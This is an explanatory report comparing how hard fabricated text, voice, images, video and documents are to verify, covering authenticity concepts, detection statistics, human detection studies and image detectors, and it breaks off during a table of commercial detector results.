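# Which kinds of fabricated evidence are hardest to verify: text, voice, images, video and documents compared

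## What verifying a piece of evidence involves

Verifying evidence means deciding whether a photograph, recording, video, document or message can support the claim someone uses it to make. Judges, journalists, insurers, auditors and bank clerks all do this. Much of this work concerns fabricated evidence, which is anything someone made or altered as proof of something that did not happen. A receipt for a dinner that never took place is fabricated evidence whether someone forged it by hand or generated it with an AI model.

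Forged evidence is an old problem. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, an introduction to the discipline that grew up around suspect charters, notes that the emperor Justinian's civil code contained practical rules for recognising forgeries, and that the fifteenth-century scholar Lorenzo Valla proved that a grant from the emperor Constantine to Pope Silvester was forged. Forgery has become easier because generators, the AI models that produce text, sound, images or video, now do work that used to take a skilled editor or voice actor. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, observes that a forger can also keep trying until a version looks right, and that many institutions still rely on signs that were informative only because they were hard to fake, such as paperwork that looks real or a familiar voice.

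### Altered, misdescribed or untrue

Asking whether an item is "real" combines at least three questions: whether anyone has altered the file, whether it is what its presenter says it is, and whether its content is true.

Checking for alteration is the narrowest and most mechanical part of verification. An examiner can run a file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. Matching strings show that a copy is identical to the file it came from. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, guidance from a US working group of forensic imaging specialists, points out that this does not show that the scene in the picture is true. An AI-generated image that nobody has altered since it was made would also pass the test.

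Whether an item is what its presenter says it is depends on who made it, when, and what it records. Even an unedited photograph can be presented falsely, as when someone posts an agency's 2019 picture of a flooded street as a picture of last night's storm. The United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) similarly require whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim.

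Whether the content is true is a separate question, because a genuine letter can contain a lie. For example, a manager might write and sign a reference stating that a former employee kept the accounts for five years, when she kept them for five months. A document examiner would correctly confirm the letterhead, date and signature, but the letter would still mislead an employer who relied on it.

The U.S. Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Gilbert v. United States* (1962). Gilbert, an accountant, had endorsed two tax refund cheques with his clients' names and then signed his own name as trustee. Even assuming he had no authority to do so, the Court held that signing openly as someone's agent without authority is not forgery under the federal statute, because the signature is genuine and only the claim of authority is false.

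A forged document can contain true information. Duranti describes medieval owners who lost their deeds to fire or war and forged replacements with the same content, using counterfeit signatures and seals. The rights recorded in these deeds were real. Conversely, a genuine modern birth certificate can contain a false date because a clerk made a mistake.

The word "authentic" causes much confusion because different professions use it to ask different questions. Duranti separates legal, diplomatic and historical authenticity and treats them as wholly independent. Engineers face the same confusion over signed records of a file's history. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that a valid record does not prove the content true, and that a reader's trust in the content has to depend on trust in whoever signed the record.

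### Generated whole, altered in one place, or left alone

Someone who wants to mislead can generate an entire item, such as a voice message that no one spoke, or change one part of a genuine item, such as a digit in a bank statement or a face in a crowd. They can also leave a genuine item unchanged and lie about what it shows. A misdescribed photograph is not strictly fabricated evidence, but it deceives the same people, and a verifier has to catch it too.

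Some of these methods leave far more traces than others. A wholly generated image may contain traces of how it was made throughout. A changed digit may occupy only a few hundred pixels on an otherwise genuine page, so it is easy to miss when assessing the page as a whole. The old flood photograph contains no such traces, so even a good examination of its pixels will find nothing.

In *United States v. Osgood* (1839), a case about pension papers, the Circuit Court, S.D. New York, held that a forgery need not be fabricated in full, and that any change to an essential detail of a genuine paper is enough if it gives the paper a different meaning. The condition about meaning matters more now that generative tools are part of ordinary editing. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for checking images and video, proposes calling an item synthetic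 only where a generative step materially changed the property in question. If software generates the sky behind a car crash, the picture is worthless as evidence of the weather but may still be good evidence of the number plate. A video may need several verdicts, because one stretch can come from a camera, another from a generator, and the soundtrack from somewhere else.

### Inspecting, reading a mark, checking outside

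A verifier can inspect the item, read a mark that someone placed in it on purpose, or check it against the outside world.

Inspection uses only the item itself. A person looks and listens for anything that does not fit, runs a detector (software that scores how likely an item is to be machine-made or altered), or asks a multimodal model, a general AI model that takes images or sound as well as text. A detector's score reflects how closely an item resembles the examples used to build the detector, so it can be wrong when the item comes from a new generator or is a photograph of a printed picture. Jia and colleagues conclude that a score may justify a closer look but cannot by itself establish source, authorship or factual truth. A low score is even weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the detector was not built with examples from the generator used.

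A verifier can check a file for marks left in advance, such as watermarks and Content Credentials. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. Content Credentials, which follow an open standard named C2PA, are a cryptographically signed record attached to a file that describes how it was made and edited. Where a mark survives and the verifier can trust its issuer, reading it is more reliable than judging by appearance. But a mark exists only if the maker of the camera, generator or editing program took part in the scheme, and later handling of the file can destroy it, so a missing mark doesn't show whether a file is genuine or fabricated. Jia and colleagues warn against treating a photograph from a camera that never issued credentials the same as a generated picture whose signal someone removed, because doing so casts suspicion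 on honest photographs and makes evasion easy.

An outside check tests the item against something else, such as a bank's own ledger, a second camera or a witness. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Digital Images and Digital Video* gives the simple example of a photograph of a gun on a table, which a person who was at the scene can confirm. The quality of the fabrication doesn't matter, because even a flawless image of a fake receipt has no matching entry in the restaurant's till. An outside check is also usually the only way to learn whether the content is true.

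Checking an item's history fails when nobody kept a record or a forger has already corrupted it. In the ancient world, Duranti notes, a document counted as authentic because a temple, public office or archive had preserved it, and people eventually began to present forgeries to those offices. This is why modern investigators care about the chain of custody, the documented history of who held an item and what they did to it. Most cases need more than one check, and agreement between checks is weak evidence if they share a weakness.

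A photograph, a phone call, a scanned invoice and a paragraph of plain text differ in how much they give an inspector to examine, how well they retain marks, and how many outside records they can be checked against. A medium is hard to verify to the extent that inspection, marks and outside checks all fall short.

### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

Any check can fail by a miss, where the judge accepts a fabricated item as genuine, or by a false alarm, where the judge rejects a genuine item as fabricated. Ferrara describes how a whole society can lean toward credulity, where people believe convincing fabrications, or cynicism, where they believe nothing, including true evidence. The percentage of correct answers doesn't show which way a judge leans, because it combines how well the judge tells genuine items from fabricated ones with how readily the judge calls an item fabricated.

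Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, pulls these apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the method. Every item gives the judge some degree of suspicion, or gets a score from a detector. Fabricated items score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge picks a cut-off and calls everything above it fabricated. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, and the formula needs only two numbers:

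d′ = z(share of fabricated items caught) − z(share of genuine items wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. If a judge catches 70% of fabricated items and wrongly flags 30% of genuine ones, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.05. A judge who cannot tell fabricated items from genuine ones has a d′ of 0.

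Two judges can use very different cut-offs and still have nearly the same ability to tell fabricated items from genuine ones. A cautious judge who catches only 40% of fabricated items, with 10% false alarms, has a d′ of 1.03, and so does a suspicious judge who catches 90% with 60% false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently, and that different cut-offs turned out to be partly responsible. The remedy, which also suits a batch of doubtful invoices, was to go through all the images with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

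The formula assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Where they do not, d′ drifts as the cut-off moves.

Tests of detectors more often report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fabricated item above a random genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Under the bell-curve assumptions, one can convert d′ to AUC by dividing d′ by the square root of 2 and finding the share of the bell curve below the result, so a d′ of 1.05 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77. Tests also commonly report the equal error rate, a detector's error rate at the cut-off where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. It is 30% for the judge who has a 30% miss rate and a 30% false-alarm rate.

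Neither figure measures how well a detector performs in use, because someone has to set the cut-off before the doubtful item arrives. Jia and colleagues point to image detectors that still ranked items usefully after their cut-offs had stopped working on new material.

### What a flag is worth

If a detector catches 90% of fabricated items and raises false alarms on 5% of genuine ones, it is 18 times as likely to flag a fabricated item as a genuine one (0.90 divided by 0.05). This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the result. The probability that a flagged item is fabricated depends on both this ratio and the base rate, which is the share of all items of that type, flagged or not, that are fabricated.

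Suppose a detector flags 90% of fabricated items and 5% of genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 items are fabricated, it flags 90 of them and 495 of the 9,900 genuine items, so about 15% of its 585 flags are right. If half of the 10,000 are fabricated, it flags 4,500 of them and 250 genuine items, and about 95% of its flags are right. In general, the odds that a flagged item is fabricated are the odds before the check multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and even odds become 18 to 1.

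| Share of items fabricated before the check | Chance that a flagged item is fabricated | Chance that an unflagged item is fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |

A better detector helps less than one might hope when fabrications are rare. Jia and colleagues consider a case in which 1 item in 100 is fabricated and false alarms have been cut to 1%, and find that only about 48% of flags are correct. For 95% of flags to be correct at that base rate, a detector that catches 90% of fabrications could wrongly flag only about 1 genuine item in 2,000. Test sets with equal numbers of genuine and fabricated items don't show this problem, and Jia and colleagues call accuracy on such sets a poor guide to performance in deployment.

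The base rate is usually a guess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the misuse of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence is limited. The base rate also depends on how an item reached the verifier. Receipts drawn at random from a year's expenses are mostly genuine, but a receipt that a colleague has already queried is more likely to be fake, even if the same detector gives it the same score. An examiner who knows the detector but not the case does better to report the likelihood ratio and leave the base rate to someone who knows the circumstances.

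The certainty needed depends on the consequences of being wrong. Jia and colleagues would use a sensitive detector to choose which items to inspect, but would require the strongest corroboration before any public attribution. If 1 item in 100 is fabricated, more than four in five of the people implicated by this detector's flags would have submitted genuine evidence.

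## How well people tell real from fabricated across media

The first check on a doubtful item is usually a person looking at it or listening to it. Researchers test how well this works by showing volunteers a mix of genuine and generated items and asking which are which. If half the items are genuine, someone guessing would get about 50% right. Most of these experiments use one medium. The few that compare several are the best evidence on which media people find hardest to judge unaided.

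Volunteers in these experiments judge whether a machine made an item, not whether the item proves what someone claims. With a photograph or recording of an event, these questions are nearly the same. With text they often differ, because a tenant may use a chatbot to write a truthful letter of complaint. Scores on text are therefore a weaker guide to how well people spot forged evidence than scores on images or voices.

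### Pooled results up to 2024

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with a total of 86,155 participants. The last search for papers was in October 2024, so the figures show how well people detected the output of generators available by then. The table gives the share of AI-made items that people recognised as such.

| Medium | Share recognised | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
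|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and other audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

The confidence intervals, which are the ranges of values plausible given the data, all include 50%, so guessing cannot be ruled out for any medium. The order of the averages is also uncertain, because voice and text differ by ten percentage points while the interval for voice alone spans 45. That interval is so wide because it is based on only eight results.

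Diel and colleagues also pooled 62 results as odds ratios, and on this measure people did worse than guessing. The pooled odds ratio was 0.64, which corresponds to catching 39% of the AI-made items. People again did best on voice, at 45%. Text, which came last on the other measure, tied with video at 40%, and images came last at 35%.

### Judges, lawyers and others in 2026

In *The Authentication Illusion*, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier (2026) asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They performed at chance on images and audio, and below chance on video and text.

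Someone who sees no difference between genuine and generated videos should get about half of a balanced set right. People who reliably do worse must be noticing something and misinterpreting it, for instance by taking the poor lighting of a genuine clip as a sign of AI.

Participants' typical error with images and audio was to accept synthetic items as real, while with video and text it was to dismiss genuine items as fake. A court that relied on judgements like these would be inclined to believe a cloned voice and to doubt a genuine security video.

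Legal training gave no advantage. This matters because the US Federal Rules of Evidence leave authenticity to human judgement. Judges screen contested exhibits, lawyers test the admitted ones through cross-examination, and juries decide whether they are genuine.

### Sound and pictures together

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that sound and moving pictures help people tell real speeches from fabricated ones. It reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, mainly using 32 speeches attributed to Donald Trump or Joe Biden, half of them genuine and half invented. Different people saw or heard the same speech as a transcript, an audio recording, a silent video or a video with sound, so differences between formats could not be due to one format having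 easier speeches.

In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that half the speeches were fabricated and gave them the right answer after each one. Participants were right 57% of the time with transcripts, 64% with silent video, 81% with sound alone and 86% with full video. When 41,313 visitors to the project's website took the same test, the order was the same, though accuracy with transcripts fell to 43%. Transcript readers can only judge whether the politician would say such a thing, while listeners can also compare the voice with one they have heard many times before.

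That advantage depended partly on how the researchers made the voice. Participants recognised 83% of the fabricated videos when an actor impersonated the president, but 72% when software cloned the voice.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) found a far smaller effect in the same direction. Its 1,276 participants scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. For the thirty clips that appeared in both video formats, they were correct 55.9% of the time with sound and 50.7% without.

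Differences in design explain much of the gap between the two studies. Cooke and colleagues tried to simulate scrolling through a social media feed. They asked participants to browse at their usual speed, gave them no feedback, and did not tell them what share of the items was synthetic. Their clips included vlogs, podcasts and film scenes, some in languages the participants did not speak, whereas Groh's participants judged two of the most familiar speakers in the world. Accuracy on audio was slightly higher in a language the listener spoke fluently (55.3%) than in a foreign one (52.3%).

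Pictures can also help people judge text. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, showed news items, social media posts and phishing messages to 785 people, mostly in the United States, India and Singapore. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.83 for social media posts with text and pictures and 0.87 for posts with text alone. If real and fabricated posts were equally common, an unbiased judge would be right about 92% and 67% of the time, respectively.

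The main cue participants reported was a mismatch between the words and the picture. Verifiers can look for this without knowing how generators work, but a careful forger can remove it. Shen and colleagues made their pictures with Stable Diffusion, which newer image generators have overtaken, so a matching picture would be easier to produce today.

### Where voice comes out easiest

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022. Each person judged one type of media, either voice recordings, portraits or news articles, and half of the items were machine-made. Removing careless and unusually fast or slow responses left 2,609 people.

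Accuracy on images was below 50% in all three countries, at 48.6% in the United States, 45.9% in Germany and 49.9% in China. Accuracy on text ranged from 51.5% to 54.5%. Accuracy on voice was 50.6% in the United States and 51.7% in China, about one point lower than on text in each country, but 59.2% in Germany. Frank and colleagues suspect that the German voice fakes were poorer, because they sounded more robotic and noisier than the others.

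They had predicted a different order, with images the most convincing, then voice, then text. One explanation they give is that the text generator, a version of GPT-3, was far larger than the speech model and trained on far more data. The other is that an article can continue from a headline in many acceptable ways, while a synthetic voice has to speak a fixed sentence with believable pitch and rhythm.

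Newer studies show a clearer advantage for voice. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy was clearly above 50% in all three voice studies, compared with three of seven results for images and two of 24 for text. Ramos did not pool the results because the studies differed too much.

People's poor results with text are partly due to the small size of the studies. More than half of the text studies had fewer than 25 judges, often specialists such as surgeons reading application essays, and two had only two judges each. Ramos calculated each confidence interval from the number of judges, so a small panel could do fairly well and still not count as better than chance. Readers of personal statements at one medical school were right 56% of the time, but there were only 17 of them. The review is therefore stronger evidence that people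 can do better than chance with voices than that they cannot with text.

### Why the rankings conflict

The table lists the four studies that compare media most directly. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the three for Frank and colleagues are for the United States, Germany and China.

| Study | Text | Images | Voice and other audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 51.5, 54.5, 52.5 | 48.6, 45.9, 49.9 | 50.6, 59.2, 51.7 | not tested |
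| Groh and colleagues, first experiment | 57 (transcripts) | not tested | 81 | 64 silent, 86 with sound |
| Cooke and colleagues | not tested | 49.4 | 53.7 | 50.7 silent, 54.5 with sound |
| Wang and colleagues | below chance | at chance | at chance | below chance |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the generators they test. A study that pairs an old speech model with a new text model will find fabricated voices easy to detect and fabricated text hard, whatever is true of the media themselves. Detection rates can vary more within a single medium than between media. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 short silent clips to 87 people. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. Ramos lists an image study in which people caught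 63.7% of AI-made pictures overall and 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

Researchers also choose their items differently. Frank and colleagues took their synthetic faces from a set that other researchers had checked by hand for visible faults, but picked their synthetic voice recordings at random, which helped make the images seem harder to detect than the voices. The five designers who made the clips for Sarfraz and colleagues produced several versions of each and kept the best. Hand-picking makes a comparison between media unfair if it is done for only one medium, but it is closer to what forgers do, since they can discard every version that looks wrong. Tests on randomly chosen output therefore probably overstate how well people detect forgeries.

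The number of items matters as much as the number of people. Wang's study used 28 items across four media, an average of seven per medium. Its 1,783 participants are enough to measure very precisely how people judge the videos it used, but other videos might give a different result. For example, Groh and colleagues report that people did significantly better than chance on 166 videos from a large public collection of deepfakes, while another team that used only 11 of those videos found no such ability.

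The share of fabricated items in a test changes the percentage correct even when the judges are equally good. Cooke's participants were right about 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of items with synthetic content. At those rates, they would score about 63% on a feed with 5% synthetic items and 44% on one with 80%. People may also shift their answers as the mixture changes. Groh and colleagues showed 1,006 people 20 speeches each, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the group that saw more fabrications was 7 points better on genuine speeches and 6 points worse on fabricated ones, possibly because people expect a roughly even split and stop calling items fabricated once they have done so often enough.

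Cooke's participants also tended to assume that items were real. They called 38.8% of the synthetic items synthetic, but also 35.4% of the authentic ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.09 and a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so a participant's judgment that an item was fake would barely change the odds that it was. The ratio was nearly 6 for full videos in Groh's first experiment. Participants in Frank's survey judged between 55% and 79% of the machine-made items to be human-made, depending on the country and medium, and Shen's participants also tended to judge items real.

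By 2026 this habit no longer held for every medium, since Wang's participants wrongly rejected genuine video and text. Sarfraz's viewers also correctly identified genuine footage of natural scenes only 48% of the time. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers were biased towards suspecting AI, but their averages support this only for that footage, because viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time across all 36 clips. A plausible explanation for the change is that people have now seen a lot of AI video and text, and have become suspicious of both faster than they have become good at recognising them. Studies from 2022 and 2026 may therefore report the same accuracy even though their participants make opposite mistakes.

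### Confidence, training and warnings

Wang's results suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is right. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Completing the task lowered their confidence, but the size of the drop had little relation to how well each person had done. *Unmasking Illusions*, a study in which 110 people judged 40 videos, also found overconfidence, with an average accuracy of 65.6%. In Groh's experiments, confidence did rise with accuracy, perhaps because the speakers were familiar, which gave participants a sound basis for their confidence. The judgement of someone who knows the voice on a recording well may therefore deserve more weight than that of an equally confident stranger.

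Knowing about the technology helps little. Cooke's participants who described themselves as highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those unfamiliar with it scored 51.1%.

People do better when experiments try to help them. Diel and colleagues pooled 15 results from such experiments and found that people recognised 65.1% of AI-made items (interval 55.2% to 74.5%). Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, report a similar figure of 62.2% for experiments on faces, and advise caution about its practical value. The help in Diel's group included feedback on earlier answers, support from AI, and caricature, in which software exaggerates the distortions in a fake so that people notice them. AI support and caricature give people a tool, so the pooled gain does not show how much training alone improves unaided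 judgement.

Feedback alone seems to improve accuracy slowly. In Groh's first experiment, where participants learned the right answer every time, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per item, or about four points over all 32.

Some of the larger gains in accuracy may come from greater suspicion. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, but 25 of its 29 videos were deepfakes. A participant who called every video fake would have scored 86%, so the test cannot show whether people learned to recognize deepfakes or just to distrust everything. An auditor who had learned to distrust everything would question far more honest receipts.

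Nobody knows how long the gains from interventions last. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and found that interventions had mixed results. Only two of the studies tested people before and after the intervention, and none of the experiments followed up with participants later. This is a serious gap because generators change every few months, and a lesson about odd hands or stiff lips becomes less useful once generators stop making those errors.

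Warnings have weaker effects than training. In *Unmasking Illusions*, forewarning made no significant difference to accuracy. Groh and colleagues tested a subtler warning by asking 200 people what came to mind about a series of speeches, without mentioning authenticity. Some saw an obvious deepfake at the start and others only at the end. Those who saw it first voiced suspicion of genuine speeches 6.3 points more often and of fabricated ones 7.4 points more often, though the second difference fell just short of statistical significance. The early example seems to have made people more suspicious of the speeches in general, whether genuine or fabricated.

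Without being prompted, people in the same experiment voiced suspicion about 32% of the fabricated videos with sound, 13% of the fabricated audio recordings and 7% of the fabricated transcripts. They also voiced suspicion about 9% of the genuine audio recordings, so cloned voices aroused only slightly more suspicion than real ones.

A warning may help more when a person can question the source. In a study Ramos describes, participants in text conversations judged their partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew it might be a chatbot, but 52% if they did not. Only 21 women took part, so the figures are uncertain. The difference still makes sense, because a person in a conversation can ask awkward questions and a reader of a finished document cannot.

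Media literacy can also change how people respond to deepfakes without making them better at detecting them. Kang and Valadez (2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* and found that media literacy altered how much deepfakes affected credibility and people's willingness to share. That may limit the spread of a fabrication, but it does not help someone decide whether a particular recording is genuine.

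### Which parts of the ranking survive

The best-supported finding is that people judge an item better when it gives them two things to compare. Groh and Cooke both tested the same clips with and without sound, and participants did better with sound, by 22 points in one study and 5 in the other. Shen's result for text with pictures is consistent with this. The advantage shrinks when a forger alters only one part. Cooke's participants correctly judged 49% of clips whose sound and picture were both synthetic, but only 43.4% of clips that combined a synthetic picture with authentic sound. Generators such as Veo 3, which produce matching speech along with the picture, may reduce the advantage further.

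People were worst at judging still images in Frank's and Cooke's studies and on one of Diel's two measures, but in Wang's study they did as well with images as with voices, and better than with video or text. Faces are particularly hard. Cooke's participants scored 46.6% on images of faces and 54.7% on landscapes. In another test, about 2,200 people judged 200 faces no better than chance, according to Science News's *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. Some AI faces look more authentic than photographs, especially to older adults, according to the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026).

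In most comparisons, people also do badly with text alone, but for a different reason. A short, fluent passage carries few traces of its author, so readers tend to judge it by whether they believe what it says. Someone forging an ordinary letter has usually made the content believable.

Voice's place in the ranking is the least well supported. People judged voices most accurately in Diel's pooled figures and Ramos's review, but in Frank's survey this was true only in Germany, and voice fell slightly behind text in the United States and China. Cooke's participants did only a little better with voices than with images or silent video, and Wang's did no better with voices than with images. People may be slightly better at judging voices, especially in a familiar language, but the advantage is too small to settle a single case. It also shrinks with age, since accuracy among Cooke's older participants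 declined most steeply for audio and video with sound.

How hard video is to judge varies between studies and types of clip. It was the easiest medium in Groh's experiments and among the hardest in Wang's, and viewers' accuracy in Sarfraz's study ranged from 43% to 79% depending on how the clip was made. When a president faces the camera, viewers can check the mouth, voice and familiar manner against one another, but a silent ten-second clip of a coastline has none of these cues.

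## Checking photographs and video

Anyone checking a doubtful photograph should first ask for the original file. Messaging apps usually shrink and compress pictures, which removes fine detail that detection software depends on. The verifier can then look at the best available file, run a detector on it and ask a multimodal model about it. The same steps apply to video, which adds motion and sound to check.

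### Looking at a photograph

A viewer can look for overly smooth textures, repeating patterns, shadows that fall in different directions, objects with misplaced parts, garbled lettering and impossible perspective. The viewer can also ask whether anyone would have had a reason to take the picture.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how well this works on the kind of pictures people send to insurers, shops and small claims courts. Their collection, SLED-1400, contains 200 genuine photographs, 20 for each of ten types of evidence. They chose ordinary pictures with poor light or framing and left out studio shots. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from the description, for a total of 1,200 synthetic pictures. The team did not pick out the best ones.

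The 136 adults who completed the test had no forensic training. Each looked at ten genuine and ten synthetic pictures and judged each one real or synthetic, or said they were unsure. When they chose real or synthetic, they were right 64.8% of the time, mistaking 34.6% of the synthetic pictures for real and 35.8% of the genuine ones for synthetic. A synthetic picture was therefore only 1.8 times as likely as a genuine one to be judged synthetic. If one photograph in ten is fabricated, a "synthetic" verdict raises the chance that a particular photograph is fabricated from 10% to about 17%.

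Accuracy varied much more between generators than between types of evidence. Participants caught 93.0% of pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues describe the last two results as indistinguishable from chance. A stricter baseline is the 35.8% of genuine photographs that the same people called synthetic, since they would flag generated pictures equally often if they saw no difference. By that standard, they had a slight ability to spot even the hardest pictures, though too little to be useful.

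The table shows the two error rates for each type of evidence. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a "synthetic" verdict, calculated from those rates.

| Type of evidence | Genuine photographs rejected | Synthetic pictures accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 51.3% | 29.1% | 1.4 |
| Environmental damage | 38.6% | 27.6% | 1.9 |
| Car damage | 38.0% | 27.8% | 1.9 |
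| Food spoilage | 37.0% | 39.0% | 1.6 |
| Plant damage | 35.7% | 37.4% | 1.8 |
| Clothing defects | 32.5% | 38.3% | 1.9 |
| Electronics damage | 31.2% | 43.1% | 1.8 |
| Delivery scenes | 29.3% | 36.9% | 2.2 |
| Household damage | 28.6% | 37.2% | 2.2 |
| Product defects | 27.5% | 35.1% | 2.4 |

The figures for household damage rest on only 71 judgements. Receipts stand out because people rejected more than half of the genuine ones. In their written reasons, they cited creases, warping and uneven alignment, which are normal in photographs of thermal paper. Telling people to look harder for faults would probably make this worse. Tan and colleagues instead recommend training people on the ordinary imperfections of real photographs.

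Participants were less accurate when they took longer. They were right 72.0% of the time in their fastest fifth of answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% in their slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, probably because they spent longer on pictures they found difficult. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found the opposite with photographs of men and women. The 165 participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, were right 54% of the time, and did better when they looked for longer. The generated pictures were the most convincing of several Midjourney attempts. Both results make sense if looking longer helps for the first ten or fifteen seconds but not for the next hundred.

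In Tan's test, participants' confidence predicted their accuracy better than their speed did. Accuracy rose from about 30% among people who rated their confidence at 2 out of 7 to 82% among those who rated it at 7. The test may understate what a careful examiner can do, because the pictures were at most 450 pixels high on the screen and participants could not zoom in. Nearly all the reasons participants wrote for their answers were in Chinese, so the sample may not represent people elsewhere.

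### How image detectors work

Software can help check whether a photograph came from a particular camera. The pixels on an image sensor differ slightly in their response to light, so every picture from one camera contains the same faint pattern of noise. An examiner who has the camera, or a few dozen pictures from it, can isolate this pattern by averaging pictures and then test the doubtful photograph for it. A match links the photograph to that camera, and a patch without the pattern suggests that someone replaced that part. A generated picture has no such pattern unless a forger copies one in. The method doesn't help when nobody knows which camera to compare.

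Frequency analysis uses traces left by the image generator. A Fourier transform separates a picture into stripe patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes that change from one pixel to the next. Many generators make a small picture first and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint regular grid. The grid shows up as unusually strong stripes at particular widths.

Most current detectors use learned features. Developers train a neural network on many labelled genuine and generated pictures until its scores separate the two groups, without specifying which traces it should use. These detectors often work well on pictures from generators that were in the training set and badly on others, which *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) calls the central open problem. Some developers try to solve it by starting from a large network that has already learned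 to match pictures with captions. Others, as with the open-source detector DRCT, train on genuine photographs that a generator has reconstructed, so that the network learns the faint changes that reconstruction leaves.

### Why copies and small edits defeat them

These methods all depend on very fine detail. Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels, which blurs the finest stripes and puts the sensor pattern out of line with the reference. JPEG compression discards fine detail first and adds a blocky pattern of its own. If most of the genuine pictures used to train a detector are JPEGs and most of the generated ones are not, the detector may learn to detect compression instead. Deshmukh and colleagues cite research that traced some detectors' apparently high accuracy to shortcuts like this.

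Small edits cause a different problem, because many detectors shrink the picture to a few hundred pixels across and give it a single score. Suppose someone adds a scratch 200 pixels long to a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph of a car. When a detector shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels wide, the scratch takes up about 11 pixels, and everything around it is genuine. Deshmukh and colleagues name edits of this kind, made on a phone with Samsung's Galaxy AI, as the hardest of their eight families of fabricated pictures. A verifier can also run the detector on a crop of the disputed area from the original file, although the detector may be less reliable on a crop than on the whole pictures it was built for.

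### What detectors catch

Tan and colleagues ran three freely available detectors on SLED-1400. UnivFD caught none of the 1,200 synthetic pictures, CNNDetect caught 1.2% and the third detector caught 9.2%. All three accepted at least 97.5% of the genuine photographs, so testing them only on genuine photographs would make them seem very accurate.

Some commercial services do much better. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five commercial services, seven multimodal models and 24 open-source detectors on the same 100 pictures, 79 fabricated and 21 genuine. They chose difficult fabrications, including face swaps, stills from generated video and local edits, and 78 of the 100 pictures were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The table gives results for all five commercial services and four of the other tools.

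| Tool | Type | Fabricated pictures caught | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | commercial | 98.7% | 3 of 21 | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 83.5% | 2 of 21 | 0.890 |
| TruthScan | commercial | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 0.923 |
| Hive | commercial | 30.4% | 0 of 21 | 0.900 |
| Sightengine | commercial | 25.3% | 0 of 21 | 0.702 |
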